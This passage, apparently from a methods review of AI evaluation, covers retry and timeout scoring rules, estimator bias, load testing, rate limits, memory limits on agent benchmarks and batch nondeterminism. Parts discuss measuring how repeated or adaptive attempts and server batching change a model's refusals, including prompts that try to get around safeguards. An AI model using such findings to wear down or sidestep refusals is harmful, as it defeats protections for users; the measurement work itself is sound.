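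*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reruns trials after provider outages, bursts of rate-limit errors and containers that fail to start, but not after agent timeouts or refusals of the task. Deciding by cause is fairer if the evaluators diagnose each fault correctly. Some causes are ambiguous, though. Rate-limit errors, for example, can be partly the agent's fault, because an agent that makes far more calls than necessary will reach the limit more often.

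Excluding runs with equipment faults avoids reruns but may remove a large part of the data. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) leaves out about 27% of its Terminal-Bench runs for this reason. If an agent passed half of the remaining runs, its pass rate across all the runs could have been from 36.5% to 63.5%. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, the same rule made no difference because all 16 published runs produced a valid grade on all 555 tasks.

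Timeouts need their own rule because an agent may have finished the work before time ran out. In the Terminal-Bench data, 11.8% of the timed-out runs passed when graded. The table applies four published rules to an invented log of 100 runs: 30 correct, 30 wrong, 20 timeouts (two of which had produced correct work) and 20 equipment crashes.

| Rule | Used in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts and crashes both score zero | Xue and colleagues | 30/100 = 30% |
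| Timeouts graded, crashes after the start count as failures | *InfraBench* | 32/100 = 32% |
| Timeouts count as failures, crashes excluded | *CRM-Agent-Bench* | 30/80 = 37.5% |
| Timeouts graded, crashes excluded | *Benchmarks as Software* | 32/80 = 40% |

Some retries achieve nothing under any of these rules. If a file is missing or a command always fails, c is 1 for that task and every rerun ends in the same crash. *ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026) calls this retry amplification, because the agent spends its budget without getting new information. The paper compares two versions of an agent on 53 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. The version with more planning and recovery steps solved 27 tasks, while the original solved 29. Its logs contained 282 mentions of tool failures, compared with 170 for the original, and its estimated cost was $232, compared with $197.

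The extra cost is consistent with Mittal's explanation, but the fall in accuracy is weak evidence for it. Six tasks went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about three times in four. The new version also changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of retries. Mittal's advice is still reasonable. A harness should limit retries for each task and tool, and stop when another call is unlikely to help.

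### Stopping at the first success

Testers can save money by moving on to the next request as soon as an attempt succeeds, but this can badly distort the estimated success rate per attempt. Suppose a tester repeats each request until it first succeeds, divides one by the number of attempts, and averages these ratios across requests. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success, the average is about 26% instead of 10%.

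The reason is that lucky requests get too much weight. One request in ten succeeds immediately and contributes a ratio of 100%. A request that needs 20 attempts contributes 5%, which is too close to the true rate to balance it. If p is the chance of success per attempt, the first success comes on attempt t with probability p(1 − p)^(t−1), so the expected ratio is

Σ p(1 − p)^(t−1)/t = −p × ln(p)/(1 − p)

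For p = 0.1 this is 0.1 × 2.303/0.9, or 25.6%. Stopping after ten attempts and counting requests without a success as zero lowers it only to 23.5%.

When each request is retried until it succeeds, dividing all successes by all attempts works well for a large set of requests with the same success probability p. Real requests differ, and this method gives too much weight to difficult ones because they take more attempts. Suppose half the requests succeed 50% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, so the true average is 30%. Requests in the first half need two attempts on average and those in the second half need ten, so the combined ratio is 2 successes in 12 attempts, or 16.7%. Averaging each request's ratio of successes to attempts would give about 47%, because on average that ratio overestimates the success rate for every request.

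The soundest alternative is to choose the number of attempts in advance and make all of them, even after a success. The average of the per-request rates is then an unbiased estimate of the per-attempt rate, and the tester can also calculate the any-attempt and every-attempt rates. If this requires too many queries, the tester can estimate the per-attempt rate from only the first attempt at each request.

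Another option is to retry each request until it reaches a fixed number of successes, k, where k is at least 2. If the k-th success comes on attempt T, the estimate (k − 1)/(T − 1) is correct on average. For example, if k is 3 and the third success comes on the 21st attempt, the estimate is 2/20, or 10%. This holds for each request separately, so differences between requests don't bias the average. But a request with a very low success rate may take an impractical number of attempts, and capping the attempts would bring back some bias.

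A tester who wants only the any-attempt rate can stop retrying a request once it succeeds. The rate for five attempts depends only on which requests succeeded by the fifth, so retrying a request that has already succeeded would not change it.

Rerunning a whole test until the score looks good creates a similar bias. For one agent on one model, Xue and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.04 between three runs, both in the overall score and in the gain from retained experience. If variation of that size is normally distributed, reporting only the best of three runs would add about 0.03 on average, which is more than the 0.02 improvement in the gain that they report for their modified agent. They averaged three runs instead of choosing the best, and say that the improvement is smaller than the variation between runs.

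### Fresh, continued and adaptive attempts

Repeated attempts also differ in what carries over from earlier ones. In a fresh attempt, the tester sends the same request in a new conversation. In a continued attempt, the earlier requests and replies stay in the conversation. In an adaptive attempt, a person or program changes the request in response to earlier replies, in the same conversation or a new one.

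The usual any-attempt formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, can describe fresh attempts at one request because each has the same p. Continued attempts don't meet this condition because the input now includes the model's earlier refusal. That refusal may make another more likely, or the added text may change the model's answer. In adaptive attempts, the request itself changes depending on what has already failed.

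A more general formula allows the probability to change. Let h(i) be the chance of success on attempt i, given that all the earlier attempts failed. Then

chance of success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − h(1))(1 − h(2))…(1 − h(N))

Suppose the chance on the first attempt is 10% in each of three cases.

| Type of attempt | Chance on each attempt after earlier failures | Success within five attempts |
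|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 41% |
| Continued, with refusals becoming more likely | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.6% | 18% |
| Adaptive, with the user learning | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 85% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why a single-attempt rate can't predict the result of a longer exchange. A tester estimating the rate for five attempts also can't count ten turns in one conversation as ten separate attempts. The standard estimate treats any five of the ten as equally good evidence, but later turns in a conversation depend on earlier ones.

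The tester can instead treat the whole conversation as one attempt, restart it many times, and record the turn on which the event first occurs. The share of conversations with an event by turn five estimates the rate for five turns. For adaptive attempts, the tester also has to replace the person or reset the program that revises the requests, because anything learned in one conversation could affect the next.

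Starting a new conversation doesn't always make an attempt independent of earlier ones. Xue and colleagues started every session with an empty conversation, but in one condition they let agents use memories, files and skills saved from earlier sessions. The saved material raised the average score from 0.52 to 0.71 with GLM-5.1 as the underlying model, and from 0.57 to 0.73 with Kimi K2.6. The effect was less consistent for individual groups of tasks. With MiniMax-M2.7, it raised the score by 0.44 in one group and lowered it by 0.23 in another.

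These sessions used related tasks instead of repeating one request, and they didn't measure refusals, so the figures can't show how fast a safeguard weakens. They do show that an agent's earlier work can improve or worsen its later results. A tester who wants fresh attempts must clear the agent's memory and files as well as the conversation. *InfraBench* sets up a new environment for each of its three attempts per task.

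In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Method B, which was adaptive, succeeded on 16% of requests with one search and 64% with five. If each search had an independent 16% chance on every request, five searches would succeed on 58% of requests. With only 50 requests, 64% is within sampling error of 58%. The independence formula may therefore be a reasonable approximation across complete searches, even though it fails across the rounds of a single search.

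## Throughput, time limits and computing resources

Throughput is the number of requests that a system finishes per second. Latency is the time from the submission of a request to the end of the reply, and the error rate is the share of attempts that end in an error. None of these counts wrong answers, so testers also need a measure that combines speed with quality:

correct answers per second = throughput × share of attempts answered correctly

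Suppose server A finishes 100 requests a second with 2% failures and server B finishes 140 with 20% failures, where a failure is anything other than a correct answer. Server B delivers more correct answers, 112 a second compared with 98, but each request to it is ten times as likely to fail. Neither the rate of correct answers nor the failure rate is enough to choose between them, because which server is better depends on how people use it.

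| Situation | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per second at full load | 98 | 112 |
| Correct answers per second if users send only 90 requests a second | 88 | 72 |
| Share of requests answered correctly if users send 150 a second and the server rejects the excess | 65% | 75% |
| Agent tasks finished per second if each task needs 20 correct calls in a row | 4.0 | 0.3 |

The second row holds only if the failure rates stay the same at lower load. In the third row, server A turns away 50 requests a second, which are not counted in its 2% failure rate. In the last row, an agent stops at its first failed call, so it completes 67% of tasks on server A and 1.2% on server B, where most of the capacity goes to tasks that never finish.

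The kind of failure also matters. If server B's failures are visible errors, an overnight job can resend those requests and still finish sooner. If they are wrong answers that look right, someone has to find them among the correct answers, and server B produces 28 of them every second.

### Two ways to generate load

A test program can wait for each reply before sending the next request, or send requests on a fixed schedule whether or not earlier replies have arrived. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, call the first a closed system and the second an open one. Most of the web-testing tools they surveyed were closed, and the documentation often didn't make clear which kind a tool was.

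In a closed test that sends each new request as soon as a reply arrives, the number of connections sets the pace:

connections = throughput × average latency

With 20 connections and replies that take 5 seconds, the tester makes 4 attempts a second. If the server slows down and replies take 50 seconds, the tester makes 0.4 attempts a second, so it collects the least data when the server is slowest.

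Suppose a server runs normally for 50 minutes, with a 1% error rate, and then slows down for 10 minutes, with 50-second replies and a 30% error rate.

| | Waits for replies, 20 connections | Fixed schedule, 4 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the 50 normal minutes | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Attempts in the 10 slow minutes | 240 | 2,400 |
| Errors | 192 | 840 |
| Measured error rate | 1.6% | 5.8% |

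The slow period lasts a sixth of the hour but accounts for only 2% of the closed tester's attempts. A user who arrived at a random moment would have had a 5.8% chance of an error.

Gil Tene, who named this problem coordinated omission, illustrated it in a 2013 online discussion with Vladimir Sitnikov. In his example, a business wants to answer its phone within three rings and tests itself by calling once a minute from 9 to 5. The operator leaves for an hour at noon. The noon call rings for the whole hour, so the tester never makes the next 59 calls. The test records 420 prompt answers out of 421 calls, or 99.76%. If the tester had made the missing calls, the figure would have been 420 out of 480, or 87.5%.

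Sitnikov suggested that a test which waits for each call to finish before making the next is accurate when the real system has only one user, who also waits. Tene replied that the business's only client may first call at 12:30, when the tester was still waiting on an earlier call.

Tene proposes adding the missing waits to the results afterwards. Another participant objected that this still understates the delays, because the missing requests would have lengthened the queue and slowed everything further. The objection is strong for someone testing their own server, but it matters less for a customer of a large AI provider, whose test is a tiny part of the provider's traffic. That customer can keep a closed harness, calculate an error rate for each minute and average those rates, which gives 5.8% in the example.

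Closed tests can also overstate the error rate. If a server rejects requests in a tenth of a second, 20 connections can make 200 attempts a second. One minute of such rejections in an otherwise perfect hour would produce 12,000 errors and a measured error rate of 46%, compared with 1.7% on the fixed schedule. Harnesses that pause after an error largely avoid this. Quick rejections also lower the average latency, so a failing server can look fast. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* therefore recommends tracking the latency of successful and failed requests separately.

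The choice of method affects measured latency even without an outage. Schroeder and colleagues ran both kinds of test at the same server load and found that average response times could be at least ten times as long in the open test, because its queue has no fixed limit, whereas a closed test with 20 connections never has more than 20 requests waiting. The difference was still large with 1,000 simulated users.

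Real users fall between the open and closed models because they arrive independently, send a few requests one after another and leave. On web servers and databases, Schroeder and colleagues found that such traffic behaves like an open system if users send up to about five requests per visit, and like a closed one if they send about ten or more. If that carries over to AI services, short chats are closer to the open model and long agent tasks to the closed one. A tester who only wants to know whether a model's answers are right does not need an open test, because a queue adds errors and delay but no information about the answers.

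### Rate limits, overload and timeouts

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, each customer has separate caps for each class of model on requests per minute (counting every submission), input tokens per minute and output tokens per minute. Capacity refills continuously, so a cap of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second. A harness that sends 20 requests at once and then waits 40 seconds can get errors even though it stays under 60 a minute.

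The output cap usually matters most for models that write long replies. Suppose a model writes 4,000 tokens a minute on each connection. At Anthropic's lowest standard limits, Claude Opus 5.5 has a cap of 400,000 output tokens a minute, enough for 100 connections. The Claude Fable 5 models share a cap of 100,000, enough for 25. A tester who ran both at 100 connections would get few rate-limit errors from Opus 5.5 and many from Fable 5, and might conclude that Fable 5 was less reliable.

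Rate limits apply to a whole organisation, and Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 share one limit, so a colleague's job on Opus 4.6 can cause errors in a test of Opus 4.8. On most models, input that the server has stored from an earlier call (cached input) doesn't count towards the input cap. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, a cap of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million. Repeated attempts can reuse cached input, so ten attempts at each of 100 long requests may run with fewer errors than one attempt at each of 1,000.

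The error codes give some idea of the cause, as Anthropic's *Claude API errors* explains.

| Code | Cause | Does waiting help? |
|---|---|---|
| 429 with a retry-after header | The customer exceeded a rate limit | Yes, after the stated number of seconds |
| 429 at the monthly spending cap | The customer's spending reached the cap for its tier | Not until next month, unless Anthropic raises the cap |
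| 504 | The request took too long to process | Perhaps, although a long request may time out again |
| 529 | The service is temporarily overloaded | Usually |

The first two rows share the code 429, so a tester who attributes every 429 to heavy traffic may be including billing problems in the count. According to Anthropic, a 529 can result from high traffic across all its customers, while a sudden jump in one customer's traffic can trigger a 429 even below the usual limits. When a reply arrives in pieces, an error can also occur after the success code is sent, so a log that stores only the code will record an incomplete answer as a success.

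The number of connections can change a score as well as an error rate. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the questions it receives, but 10% of attempts end in rate-limit errors after the harness runs out of retries. If those errors count as failures, the model scores 72%. A tester using few enough connections to avoid these errors would score the same model at 80%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, found this effect in practice. It ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through various providers, four times with each, retried errors up to three times and counted any remaining errors as failures. Rate-limit errors substantially lowered the scores for some providers. Other providers cut replies off before the agreed length, which is harder to notice because it looks like an ordinary wrong answer. Epoch AI calls provider bugs and instability the largest source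 of evaluation errors, and it had more trouble with a new model, GLM-4.6, than with established ones.

Scoring errors as failures suited that experiment because Epoch AI was comparing providers. When it publishes scores for models, it reruns errors until almost none remain. Both rules are sensible, but the scores from the provider comparison mostly reflect how the servers performed and would be misleading as a ranking of models.

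Timeouts cause the same problem in tests of agents. An agent that makes 100 model calls of 10 seconds each needs about 17 minutes. If heavier traffic doubles the latency, the agent needs about 33 minutes and misses a 30-minute limit, even though it would have made the same decisions. Raising the number of connections can cause this delay if it triggers rate-limit errors and the harness pauses while the task's clock keeps running.

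An earlier version of UK AISI's guide to Inspect, which then used ten connections by default, warned that more connections could make a test slower by triggering rate limits. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* gives the example of rerunning a failed evaluation with fewer connections. This is a good way to obtain a clean accuracy score but a bad way to measure the error rate, because the rerun replaces the errors that the original traffic caused.

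### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Agents' scores also depend on the computer they work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that running Terminal-Bench 2.0 on the company's own cluster produced scores that didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of equipment errors.

The cause was how the cluster enforced the memory and processor allowance that Terminal-Bench recommends for each task. A container has a guaranteed amount of resources and a limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use ended the task. The service behind the official leaderboard allows temporary overuse.

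Anthropic then ran the test at six resource settings, from this strict one (1×) to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Change in setting | Equipment errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From 1× to 3× | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | Rose about 2 points, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| From 3× to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose almost 4 points |
| From 1× to no limit | Fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | Rose 6 points (p < 0.01) |

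Below about 3×, extra memory mostly prevented crashes. Above that point, it seems to have made tasks easier. Errors fell by 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so the drop in errors can't explain the whole rise, even if every rescued run succeeded. Anthropic's explanation is that agents could now use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites. It reports a significance test for the total rise but not for the rise above 3× alone, so the 3× threshold is less certain than the overall increase.

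The evidence on the lower range is also weaker than Anthropic's account suggests. A p-value of 0.40 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 40% of the time. For a rise of 2 points, it implies a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 7 points. The result is therefore compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the whole 6 points.

Anthropic says it observed in the data that most of the runs that crashed at 1× would have failed anyway. The totals neither confirm this nor rule it out. If the agent normally succeeded in 60% of its runs, preventing crashes in a random 3.7% of runs would raise the success rate by about 2.2 points, close to the observed rise. Elsewhere Anthropic describes most of the crashes as unrelated to the model's ability, which fits the totals at least as well.

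Memory limits can favour one AI model over another. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any solution code. AI models that write the mathematics from scratch are unaffected, but they lose this advantage under a generous limit. Both limits give a fair test, but they test different skills.

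The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix faults in real software. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found scores 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory, but gives no margin of error. With 2,270 runs per setting, the standard error of the difference is √(2w/2,270), where w is the average of p(1 − p) over problems, as before. The effect is probably real if w is 0.05, which gives a standard error of 0.66 points, but could be due to chance if w is 0.1, which gives 0.94 points. Scores rose steadily with memory, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

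Anthropic recommends that tests state the guaranteed amount of computing resources and the kill limit separately, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench, it suggests a kill limit of three times the guaranteed amount. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, Anthropic used this arrangement for its published Terminal-Bench score for Claude Opus 4.6. A weakness of the criterion is that small experiments are noisier, which makes a wide gap between the two settings easier to justify.

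Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for Terminal-Bench, but the experiments rigorously tested only Claude models, and a smaller margin may be enough for tests that need less memory. The company's engineers report anecdotally that pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because heavy traffic slows the model's replies, but they didn't measure the effect. Anthropic suggests running a test at several times and on several days, which would show whether the variation exists and average out much of it.

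### When time runs out

*Benchmarks as Software* reports that more than half of all failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the same test, ended because the agent hit the standard time limit. The share was 68% for agents running in Claude Code and 18% for those in Google's Gemini CLI, although the two harnesses ran different models. Timeouts also outnumbered wrong answers among the weakest agents, which included Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT 5.4 mini in a basic harness called Terminus-2.

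A timeout doesn't show whether an agent was too slow or unable to do the task. The researchers therefore raised the time limit in steps to as much as 32 times the original. At the original limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, and the longer limit closed most of that gap. For GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex mainly made the models faster, but a comparison at the original limit alone would have suggested that it made them much more capable.

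The smaller open models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, also solved many more tasks when given more time, but they levelled off below the stronger models. They were therefore limited mainly by time under the standard rules, and by ability once they had plenty of time.

The researchers interpret the recovered points as a matter of speed more than capability. But the two are hard to separate fully, because an agent with 32 times as long can also try more approaches and check its work. An agent that finds the answer on its fifth idea differs in more than speed from one that finds it on the first. A customer who needs the work done within the hour may not care about the difference, and for that customer the score under the standard limit is more useful.

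When a limit is set in minutes, results also depend on the speed of the provider's servers. A limit on output tokens would avoid this, but it would penalise models that write at length. *Benchmarks as Software* plots the share of tasks solved against both time and tokens, so readers can choose the limit that suits their needs. On the repaired test, GLM 5.1 reached a high share in much less time than the other agents, which a single score at a generous limit would not show.

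Some of the original limits were too tight. The volunteers who wrote the tasks had based the limits on their own use, and in some cases the known correct solution or the grading program reached them. Eight of the 28 repaired tasks had faults in their environment or resources. Where resources were the problem, the new limits are at least 1.5 times what the correct solution and the grading program need. This guarantees that the task is possible, but an agent that has to search for the solution will need more resources than a program that already contains it.

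Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, had earlier repaired the task environments and reported that the repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. They included installing a program that Claude Code had crashed without, so the 5.5-point gain doesn't measure the effect of resources alone.

### Is it neutral to remove equipment failures?

The 27% of runs that *Benchmarks as Software* excludes include several kinds of failure, and excluding some kinds can bias the results more than excluding others. An expired password can stop a run before the agent has done anything. But the agent may have caused a container crash itself, since Anthropic's experiment shows that an agent's choices can exhaust the memory.

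Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks under a strict memory limit. Agent X installs large packages and agent Y does not.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong | 24 | 36 |
| Killed for using too much memory | 20 | 0 |
| Score if crashes count as failures | 56% | 64% |
| Score if crashes are excluded | 70% | 64% |

Excluding the crashes reverses the order of the two agents. But if agent X would have failed most of those 20 tasks even with more memory, as Anthropic believes was true of its own crashed runs, the 70% is too high. Rerunning the 20 tasks with a higher memory limit would test this directly, though agent Y would need the same limit for a fair comparison.

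The filter also treats two effects of the same fault differently. It keeps runs that time out because a provider's servers are slow, counting them as agent timeouts, but removes runs that end in errors because the servers failed completely. An agent on a slow provider therefore looks worse than an agent on one that sometimes fails outright. Grading the work left at a timeout corrects only a little of this bias. The 11.8% of timed-out runs that passed had evidently finished the work in time, but an unknown number of the others would have passed on a faster server.

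Filtering can change a study's description of failure as well as its scores. Suppose a filter removes 27 of 100 runs, and the remaining 73 split about evenly between passes and failures. If half of those failures are timeouts, timeouts account for about 18 runs. They are 50% of the failures after filtering, but only about 29% if the 27 removed runs also count as failures. A report that half of failures are timeouts would then describe the agents accurately but overstate the share of timeouts among the failures a customer experienced.

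Excluding fewer runs distorts a score less, whatever the cause. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Depending on the results for the missing 23 problems, the score on the full set could vary by at most 4.6 percentage points. When more than a quarter of the runs are missing, comparisons between agents are reliable only if each agent is missing about the same share of runs, on tasks of about the same difficulty.

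## Whether server load changes the model's answers

Heavy traffic can change what a model writes, even when every request succeeds, because of rounding in the server's arithmetic. The effect is easiest to see at temperature 0, where sampling adds no variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how it happens.

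1. Traffic sets the batch size. A request that arrives at a busy moment shares its batch with more requests than one that arrives at a quiet moment.
2. The batch size can change the order of additions. A model computes each token by adding up many long lists of numbers. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor can handle a complete sum for one request. In a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add their subtotals.
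3. A different order of additions can round to a different total.
4. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, this tiny difference can put the other one ahead.
5. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the replies diverge from that point.

The third step happens because computers store numbers with limited precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. BF16 can store 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. The exact sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 is 1.0043, which BF16 has to round.

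(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds to 1

The two small numbers together are large enough to raise the total to the next value the format can represent, but each is rounded away if the computer adds it to 1 separately. In FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

Yuan and colleagues also give an example in which a model's choice between two likely words changed from one run to another. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it wrote "have" instead.

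Thinking Machines Lab disputes the popular explanation that a model's answers vary because the processor's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, and quotes the paper by Yuan and colleagues as an example of this mistake. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will give the same replies, but no user can control what other users send.

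Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that for about 1% of tokens, the leading candidate was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. At that rate, a 1,000-token reply would contain about ten of these near-ties. If each token has a probability p of flipping to another candidate, the chance that a reply of L tokens diverges is 1 − (1 − p)^L, the same formula as for failure in any of N attempts.

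*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports that token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved. Load should therefore affect only borderline refusals. A model that starts a refusal with a probability of 99.9% should still do so on a busy server, but one that is evenly split between refusing and answering might respond differently.

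### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

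Thinking Machines Lab then repeated the test with batch-invariant computation, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, ordinary software might divide 1,000 items into four groups of 250 on a quiet server and fewer groups on a busy one. Batch-invariant software always uses the same group size, such as 256, which gives three full groups and a remainder of 232. This time all 1,000 replies were identical, which is strong evidence that batching had caused the differences.

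The fixed order makes the server slower, because it can no longer use the fastest method for each batch size. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, ordinary software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than ordinary software. Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise the batch-invariant software.

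vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, now includes a batch-invariant mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta version, lists the models that its developers have checked, and warns that it may reduce speed. Testers who run open models themselves can use it to remove this source of variation.

The Feynman experiment used one harmless question and compared exact wording, so it doesn't show how often load changes a refusal. Almost any grader would give "Queens, New York" and "New York City" the same label. A refusal also usually appears in the first few words, before the reply has had many chances to diverge. Load may change refusals more often in reasoning models, because they write long working notes before the answer.

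### Effects on accuracy and length

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025) measured how much such differences affect test scores. The researchers ran four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming tests at temperature 0. They used 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table shows the standard deviations across these configurations in BF16. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones.

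| Model | Accuracy, AIME'24 | Accuracy, MATH500 | Answer length, AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 1.59 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0.83 points | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0.94 points | 119 tokens |

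The abstract reports these results as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens. Both figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the highest and lowest results is wider. But the 9% comes from a test where each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the same model varied by only about 1 point on MATH500. In FP32, each of the four models had the same accuracy on AIME'24 in every configuration.

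Most of these figures combine the effects of batch size and hardware, but the appendix separates them for the Qwen-based reasoning model. In BF16, the model scored 46.7%, 46.7% and 36.7% on AIME'24 at batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32 on two A100 processors, and 43.3%, 53.3% and 46.7% on four. Larger batches didn't consistently raise or lower the score. The six scores averaged 45.6%, slightly above the FP32 score, which stayed at 43.3%. Batching seems to have added noise to the score without making the model worse.

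Repeated attempts average out most of this noise. When Yuan and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and averaged 64 attempts per problem, the same model's AIME'24 score had a standard deviation of 0.37 points across six configurations in BF16. The standard deviation was higher in FP32, at 0.74 points, so the remaining variation probably came from ordinary sampling.

It is unclear whether larger batches make token probabilities more variable. Fu and colleagues found that they do, while Yuan and colleagues found that they slightly reduce variation. The studies measured different things, since Fu and colleagues ran each question 50 times alongside other questions on a single processor, while Yuan and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and changed the type and number of processors.

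Changing the hardware has a larger effect than changing the batch. Cooper and colleagues ran three open models on four tests at temperature 0. On the same type of processor, up to 25% of pairs of replies differed between runs, which they attribute to changes in the batches. Across three types of processor, the replies to 31% to 100% of problems were not all the same. When three replies aren't all the same, at least two of the three pairs must differ, so at least 21% to 67% of pairs differed across processors.

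### Refusals at different batch sizes

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, May 2026) tests whether batching changes refusals. It combines four experiments that compare the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature 0. Three groups of prompts concern safety: harmful instructions, attempts to get around safeguards, and questions that test for bias. The other three are capability controls, made up of ordinary questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. If batching changes the labels on both kinds of prompt equally often, it is affecting the model's output in general, not specifically its safeguards.

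The initial experiment used three small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, batch sizes from 1 to 32, and 31,410 graded replies. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.14%. In most of these tests, Kadadekar sent the prompts at the same time and relied on the server to batch them. When he submitted them as a single list, which forces the server to batch them, 0.80% of safety labels changed.

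Kadadekar then read 63 replies whose labels had apparently changed and found that only 17 of the changes were real. Most of the others were grading mistakes, such as giving a refusal a different label because the model had reworded it. Correcting for this lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%, or one reply in 600. The grading mistakes also weaken the contrast between safety and capability, because rewording is more likely to cause errors in a program that looks for refusals than in one that checks a multiple-choice answer.

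A larger experiment with 15 models and 127,224 records found that safety labels didn't generally change more often than capability labels. They changed 0.94 times as often. Depending on the model, safety labels changed in 0% to 2.39% of comparisons. The type of safety training didn't explain the differences between models, although 15 models are too few to rule out a connection.

Models whose text changed more often under batching also had more changes in their safety labels (correlation 0.91). This was the best predictor, and Kadadekar suggests using it to screen models before deployment. Part of the correlation may come from the grader, however. Nobody checked these labels by hand, and a grader that mislabels reworded refusals will record more changes for a model that rewords more often. If only 27% of the label changes were real, as in the initial experiment, the highest rate would fall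 from 2.39% to about 0.6%.

In another experiment, Kadadekar tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the model's answers. He kept the batch size at 8 and varied those requests over 14,250 records. He found no overall effect, but the experiment could reliably detect only a change of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate of 0.16% from the initial experiment. He could confirm a shared batch for only 22.1% of cases. The result rules out a large effect but provides almost no evidence about one as small as 0.16%.

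The direction of the changes is also uncertain. In the experiment on the effect of other requests in a batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards less safe replies. But across the 15 models, 159 changes were from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. So batching doesn't seem to weaken refusals in general, although it might for a particular model.

### Testing only the prompts that changed

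To find an effect this small, a tester should send the same prompts under both conditions, for example 1,000 prompts one at a time and then again in batches of 32, and compare the two results for each prompt.

| | Refused in a batch | Answered in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Refused alone | 700 | 12 |
| Answered alone | 3 | 285 |

The refusal rate falls from 71.2% to 70.3%. Both runs used the same prompts, and the choice of prompts accounts for most of the uncertainty in each rate. Treating the runs as separate samples therefore overstates the uncertainty in the difference. It gives a standard error of about 2 points, which makes the fall of 0.9 points look like noise.

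McNemar's test, a paired test, uses only the 15 prompts whose outcome changed and leaves out the other 985. If batching were equally likely to change an outcome in either direction, the 15 changes would be like 15 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen by chance only 3.5% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that batching reduced refusals.

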